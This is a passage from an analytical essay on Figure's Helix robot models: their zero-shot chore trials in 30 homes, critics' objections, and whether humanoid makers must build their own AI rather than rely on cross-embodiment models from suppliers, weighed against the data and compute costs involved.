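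Figure then had a robot race an intern at sorting packages for ten hours. The intern won, but the robot reached 98.5 percent of the intern's result. That is impressive for a machine that can also work through the night, although one intern's result is weak evidence of how the robot compares with professional package sorters.

### Thirty homes and an apple

Critics had complained that Figure always filmed its household demonstrations in similar well-lit show homes. In September 2026 the company responded with its most informative test so far. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and used robots running Helix 2.5 to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds in them.

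Figure called the test "zero-shot" because the robots had not trained in those homes or with those objects. They had trained on the three chores elsewhere, using a separate fine-tuned version of the model for each chore, according to 박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026). In February 2025, Figure had promoted Helix as not needing a fine-tuned version for each task.

A robot got no credit for a partly finished chore, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. Figure also ran a comparison model with the same design and chore data, but without the earlier training on Index, the company's collection of recordings of people at work.

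| Chore | Required result | Without Index | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in place, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The difference between the two models is far too large to be chance. If Figure ran the trials as described, recordings of people helped the robots cope with unfamiliar homes. Figure also announced a scaling law, a predictable improvement with more data. It had trained models on four amounts of Index data and found that their errors in predicting the robot's next movement fell with each doubling. But lower prediction error doesn't necessarily mean more finished chores, and Figure compared only two models on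 chores, one trained with Index data and one without.

极客公园 reported that two other roboticists were unimpressed. Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, argued that the results proved that robots trained by imitation do not generalize, because a system that generalizes has to work everywhere, every time. Almost nothing meets that standard, and a rise from 8 to 56 percent in unseen homes suggests at least some generalization.

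Tony Zhao, who runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, raised a stronger objection. He wrote that useful work takes reliability as well as generalization, and that Figure's robot failed nearly half the time. Sunday had reported 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding clothes, but each attempt involved one garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row. If its failures were independent, a 62 percent success rate for four towels means about 89 percent for each towel, which is closer to Sunday's 99 percent but still below it.

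No outsider scored the trials. On the day of the announcement, Adcock (2026) posted four hours of video from the homes, which is more than companies usually release. But that averages only 34 seconds for each of the 420 trials, so at normal speed the video can only be a selection of what happened.

In November Adcock told employees that a new model might be the first sign of general intelligence in robots, or "baby AGI". *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (Koetsier, 2026) reports the claim and gives figures for the training data, but no test results.

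Later that month Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a competing humanoid, said that most humanoid demonstrations were staged. He suggested, for example, that a robot asked to fetch an apple would fail if someone moved the table. Five days later Adcock posted a 41-second video of a Figure 03 picking up an apple, putting it back and finding it again after a person had moved the table. The video is more convincing than most because Musk had chosen the task, but Figure still chose the room and which take to post. 快科技's *马斯克质疑机器人全靠摆拍！对手不服气* (2026) pointed out that nobody could independently verify that the robot had acted on its own. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., nobody has independently tested Figure's other home demonstrations either.

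Adcock hopes to have a robot doing several hours of chores in any home by about May 2027, though he has not promised it. The toy results give an idea of how far away that is. If the failures are independent, a 40 percent chance of putting away about 14 toys means the robot succeeds with each toy about 94 percent of the time. At that rate, it would get through ten objects in a row only slightly more than half the time. To have the same chance of getting through 100, it would have to succeed with each one more than 99 percent of the time.

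## Whether a robot maker has to build its own AI

Helix shows that a robot maker can build its own AI. In February 2025, Adcock made the stronger claim that a robot maker can't outsource its AI any more than it can outsource its hardware. Some of the arguments for this claim are much better than others.

### Fitting the model to the body

Adcock's main argument was that a company has to design the model and the body together. A command that turns the third joint by five degrees may push one robot's hand forwards and swing another's sideways. A company that makes both can also change the body to help the model. Figure, for example, put cameras in its robot's palms and trained Helix 02 to use them.

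The opposite approach is the cross-embodiment model, which a developer trains on several robot bodies and expects to run on all of them. Physical Intelligence, Google DeepMind and Nvidia all offer such models. Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, for a model released in November 2026, advertises control of "robots of any shape or size". Carolina Parada, who runs robotics there, wants to build an "intelligence layer that can be used by every robot", according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. If one model worked as well on every robot as a model specialised for that robot, robot makers would have little reason to train their own.

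Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, tested whether a model can transfer a skill to a very different robot. They work for Physical Intelligence, whose business depends on such models. They recorded laundry folding on small, light two-armed robots, then had their model fold T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are much longer and heavier and stand at the sides of the table. The training data contained no laundry folding on the UR5e, yet the model succeeded 80 percent of the time. Ten experienced teleoperators, who had also never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. On a score for how far each attempt got, the teleoperators did somewhat better, with 90.9 percent to the model's 85.6.

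The model also changed its technique. Operators of the small robots often tilted the gripper to hold the cloth against the table before lifting it, but on the UR5e the model reached straight down, which suits the position of those arms. It had therefore learned more than a sequence of movements.

The result is less general than it sounds. The model had already trained on the UR5e doing other jobs, so only the combination of robot and task was new. A humanoid maker that wanted the same benefit would first have to supply recordings of its own robot. Every robot in the study had two-finger grippers, and none took more than 50 commands a second, compared with 200 for Helix. A teleoperator's first attempt is also a lower bar than a model trained for that robot and task, because people improve with practice. Across the study, success rates were 60 to 80 percent for unfamiliar tasks or combinations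 and often above 90 percent for tasks in the training data, a difference that would matter in a factory.

*π0.7* leaves open how well a model works on a robot that is entirely absent from its training data. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) reports a test of this with two single arms. The researchers trained a model on recordings from a six-joint UR3 and ran it on a seven-joint Flexiv. Average success over six tasks was 63.9 percent on the UR3 and 62.2 percent on the Flexiv. The difference in joints mattered little because the model's commands specified the hand's target position and angle, not how far each joint should turn. This is an easy case, because both robots are arms doing the same tabletop tasks.

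Humanoid hands are a much harder case. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that transfer methods still work poorly when the new robot differs greatly from those in the training data, as in the step from grippers to dexterous hands. Google's results for Gemini Robotics 2, reported in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, are uneven. With two-finger grippers on a pair of Franka arms, the model had a 74.2 percent success rate on general picking and placing. With five-fingered hands on Apollo, a humanoid from the Texas company Apptronik, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92 percent of attempts but installed one in only 36 percent. It tied a rubbish bag in 44 percent of attempts and used a dustpan in 32 percent.

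Those numbers don't separate the effect of an unfamiliar hand from the difficulty of the tasks. Helix 2.5 still failed at 44 percent of its household chores, even though Figure builds Helix for one kind of body.

Figure's own training data also weaken the argument for designing everything together. The Index recordings that made Helix 2.5 so much better show people, whose hands differ from a robot's in size, strength and sensation, so Figure's best published result depends on transfer from one kind of body to another. Figure still had to train the model on robot data for each chore, but only this last stage of training has to fit the robot's body. An outside developer could do the broad training that comes before it.

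### Learning from failures and owning the data

When a robot drops a box, a company that owns both the robot and its AI model can add the recording to its next training run. If an outside supplier trains the model, the robot maker has to send the recording to that supplier, which must weigh the problem against those of its other customers.

Experiments by Ai and colleagues at Physical Intelligence support the idea that such recordings are valuable. Most developers throw out bad demonstrations, as Figure did for its package-sorting model. Ai and colleagues kept failed and clumsy attempts and labelled each for speed, quality and mistakes. When running the robot, they prompted the model for fast, top-quality work with no mistakes. In tests on espresso-making, box-building and laundry, a version trained without recordings of the robots' earlier autonomous runs and a version trained without the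 labels both did worse.

However, Physical Intelligence is an outside AI developer. It gets failure data by running robots and keeping the recordings, and a robot maker and its AI supplier can arrange to do the same. In July 2026, Apptronik opened a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin to collect data for training humanoids with Google DeepMind (Abdullahi, 2026, *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*). Sharing data is probably faster when one company makes both the robot and the AI, since nobody has to negotiate it. The journalist Mossalgue described the same advantage for OpenAI's planned humanoid but was unsure whether it would lead to better robots.

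Ownership of the data is a stronger reason to build in-house. A maker that gives its recordings to a supplier may improve a model that its competitors also use. The contract could forbid this, but the maker would find it hard to check what data the supplier used for training. Robot data are also scarcer than text, which was already on the internet in billions of examples.

Figure says in *Introducing Index* that it first tried to buy data, but vendors could not deliver enough of it, or enough variety and quality, so it built its own collection system. Figure had an interest in telling the story this way, since the post also advertised for people to record themselves. But at least one competitor agrees about the shortage. Sankaet Pathak, founder of the humanoid maker Foundation, told Sacra that even Tesla, with its enormous collection of driving data, had no equivalent for indoor work, and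 that "you have to collect data as you go."

Whether a maker should keep its data to itself depends on how much it has. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, describes a test of RT-1-X, a model trained on data that many laboratories had pooled from different robots. It beat the laboratories' original methods in four of five settings where data were scarce. Where one robot had plenty of data, it did not beat RT-1, the model trained on that robot's data alone. A startup with twenty robots would probably gain from pooling, while a company with Figure's resources may do better alone, so Adcock could be right about Figure even if he is wrong about robot makers in general.

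### Suppliers that become rivals

OpenAI, which has plans for a humanoid, is the obvious example of a supplier becoming a rival. Google DeepMind says it aims to serve every robot, which gives it a reason not to compete with its customers. That protects them only partly, since OpenAI had invested in several robot startups before it decided to build its own robot.

Open weights protect a maker against part of this risk. A supplier cannot withdraw a model that the maker has already downloaded, and the maker can keep training it without sharing its data with the supplier. Figure used this arrangement for the first Helix. The supplier can still sell its own robots.

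Figure still depends on powerful suppliers after leaving OpenAI. Nvidia makes both the chips that train Helix and the ones that run it inside the robot. The Next Web's *Nscale is selling Figure $3.5bn of compute and buying a stake* points out that Nvidia is an investor in both Figure and Nscale, the cloud company that will provide much of Figure's computing power. Nvidia also offers Figure's competitors a free humanoid model, GR00T N1. Figure would find Nvidia's chips harder to replace than a language model.

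### Interchangeable language models and Hark's voice

Adcock's remark that language models had become commodities is the weakest argument for building one, since it supports buying from the cheapest supplier at least as much. Physical Intelligence took the cheaper option of building on an existing model. About 4 billion of the roughly 5 billion parameters in its *π0.7* model come from Gemma 3, an open-weight vision-language model from Google. The company spent its effort on the robot data and the part of the model that produces movement. Figure took a similar approach with the first Helix but built Helix 2.5 from scratch. It must have seen some advantage in doing so, perhaps better performance or freedom from licence terms, but language models being a commodity cannot be the reason.

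Figure also appears to get its robots' speech from another company. Adcock started Hark, which develops AI models and consumer devices, and runs it separately from Figure. TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock launches Harc AI lab* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave that March, reports that Figure's robots were already using Hark's voice API. The two companies also planned to split a data centre from April, each paying for its half.

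The evidence for the voice service is weak. The summary misspells Hark throughout and describes Adcock, in March 2026, as expecting 2025 to be a big year for shipments, so it is not a careful record of what he said. But the claim is specific, and Adcock had no obvious reason to invent it.

If it is true, his 2025 claim, taken literally, is false, because Figure has outsourced some of its AI. Speech was also one of the two things OpenAI had supplied. Hark is a much safer supplier for Figure, since Adcock runs both companies and is unlikely to let one undermine the other. That is a good answer to the worry about rivals, but it has nothing to do with fitting a model to a body. A voice service can take half a second to reply without making the robot drop anything, and it needs very little information about the robot's joints.

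Adcock said he separated the companies because they had different goals. Figure works on grasping, touch and movement, and Hark works on a general interface between people and machines. Businesses usually give the same reason for outsourcing, which is that a specialist can concentrate on work that would distract them. His position makes more sense as a rule about controlling the robot's movements than as a rule about AI.

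The arrangement has a drawback for Figure's other shareholders, because Adcock has an interest on both sides of any contract between the companies. Many of them may not mind, since they have also invested in Hark. Parkway Venture Capital led Hark's funding round in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Brett Adcock’s AI hardware startup Hark raises $700m at $6bn valuation*, and had led Figure's round the previous September. At least seven other Hark investors, including Nvidia, Brookfield and Salesforce, are also listed as Figure investors in Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation* (2025).

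### What other robot makers have chosen

Apptronik is the best test of the alternative, because it builds the Apollo humanoid but develops the AI with Google DeepMind. The partnership was still producing results in 2026. In a demonstration of Gemini Robotics 2, an Apollo 2 was given one spoken instruction, then walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reported that the logistics company GXO agreed in November to a plan for up to 1,000 Apollo robots in its warehouses over four years. The plan depends on successful trials, so it shows that a large customer takes the robot seriously, but not yet that the robot is good enough.

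Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid, is also working with Google. The Verge Today's *Google deepmind gemini robotics ai models* lists it among the "trusted testers" of Gemini Robotics-ER, a model for reasoning about physical surroundings. Being a tester commits a company to very little, but in January 2026 Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind announced a partnership to use Gemini Robotics models on Atlas. Boston Dynamics has decades of experience in making robots walk and balance, so its choice counts against the view that serious robot makers have to do everything themselves.

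Tesla takes the approach Adcock argues for. It develops both its Optimus humanoid and the robot's AI in-house, and according to Mossalgue its Optimus page covers everything from perception and navigation to balance and mechanical engineering. 1X also trains its own models for its home robot Neo, but it has been less strict than Adcock's rule would require. In March 2025, Nvidia showed a 1X robot tidying a home using a version of Nvidia's GR00T N1 model with some extra training for that robot.

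These choices show that competent companies disagree, but not which of them is right. No one has published a test of Apollo, Atlas, Optimus, Neo and Figure 03 on the same chores. Koetsier reported in November that Figure had built its 1,000th Figure 03, but a production count is better evidence about Figure's factory than about Helix.

### What integration costs Figure

Figure's planned spending on AI rose quickly in 2026. In February it planned to spend at least $100 million on data that year, according to TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026). When it revealed Index in late August, it committed to spending more than $1 billion over the next 12 months. Figure wrote that the money would go to "data and compute", though some coverage treated it as the price of Index alone.

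Index pays people to film themselves doing chores or their jobs and upload the videos through a phone app. Software rejects unusable videos, and human analysts look for cheating. Index then removes near-duplicates, balances the mix of tasks and adds written descriptions. In its first four months, it received over 16 million videos and paid out $15 million, or a little under a dollar per video. Koetsier reported that by November it had 37.5 million videos and was receiving 81 minutes of new material every second. At that rate, Index collects as many hours of recordings in about six minutes as Figure used to train the first Helix, although Figure's were recordings of a robot and far more useful per hour.

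Computing power costs more than the videos. On 3 September 2026, Nscale announced that Figure had committed to an initial $3.5 billion of computing and that the companies intended to exceed $6 billion. The deal covers up to 100,000 Nvidia processors, the first of which should start running in Barstow, Texas, in the second half of 2027. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Nscale, gives the same terms. Adding the $3.5 billion to the $1 billion from August could count some of the money twice, because both include computing.

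Gonzales (2026) pointed out in *Figure AI Commits $3.5B to Nscale Compute for Its Humanoid Robot Push* that the initial commitment alone was nearly twice as much as Figure had ever raised, a total that reports put at about $1.9 billion. Yet Koetsier reported two months later that Figure had over $2 billion in cash. After four years of building robots, Figure could not have more cash than it had ever raised unless it had also earned a great deal. It has therefore probably received money that the published total leaves out. Some of it may have come from Nscale, which bought a stake of undisclosed size as part of the deal.

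That stake makes the $3.5 billion a less reliable sign of what Figure can afford. When a supplier invests in its customer, some of the money can come back to the supplier as sales. The Next Web reported that some people on Wall Street had criticised such circular deals for making demand look larger than it is. Nscale also had a reason to want a big contract at the time, because it was preparing to go public.

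A robot maker would bear some of this cost even if it bought its AI, because its licence fees would pay for the supplier's data and computing. The suppliers have large bills too. Skild AI, which develops models for many kinds of robot, raised $1.4 billion in January 2026. But Skild can divide its costs among many robot makers, while Figure has to recover its costs from its own robots. In May 2026 Adcock suggested leasing a robot to households for about $600 a month. At that price, Figure would have to lease out about 97,000 robots for five years to take in $3.5 billion, before paying to build or repair any of them.
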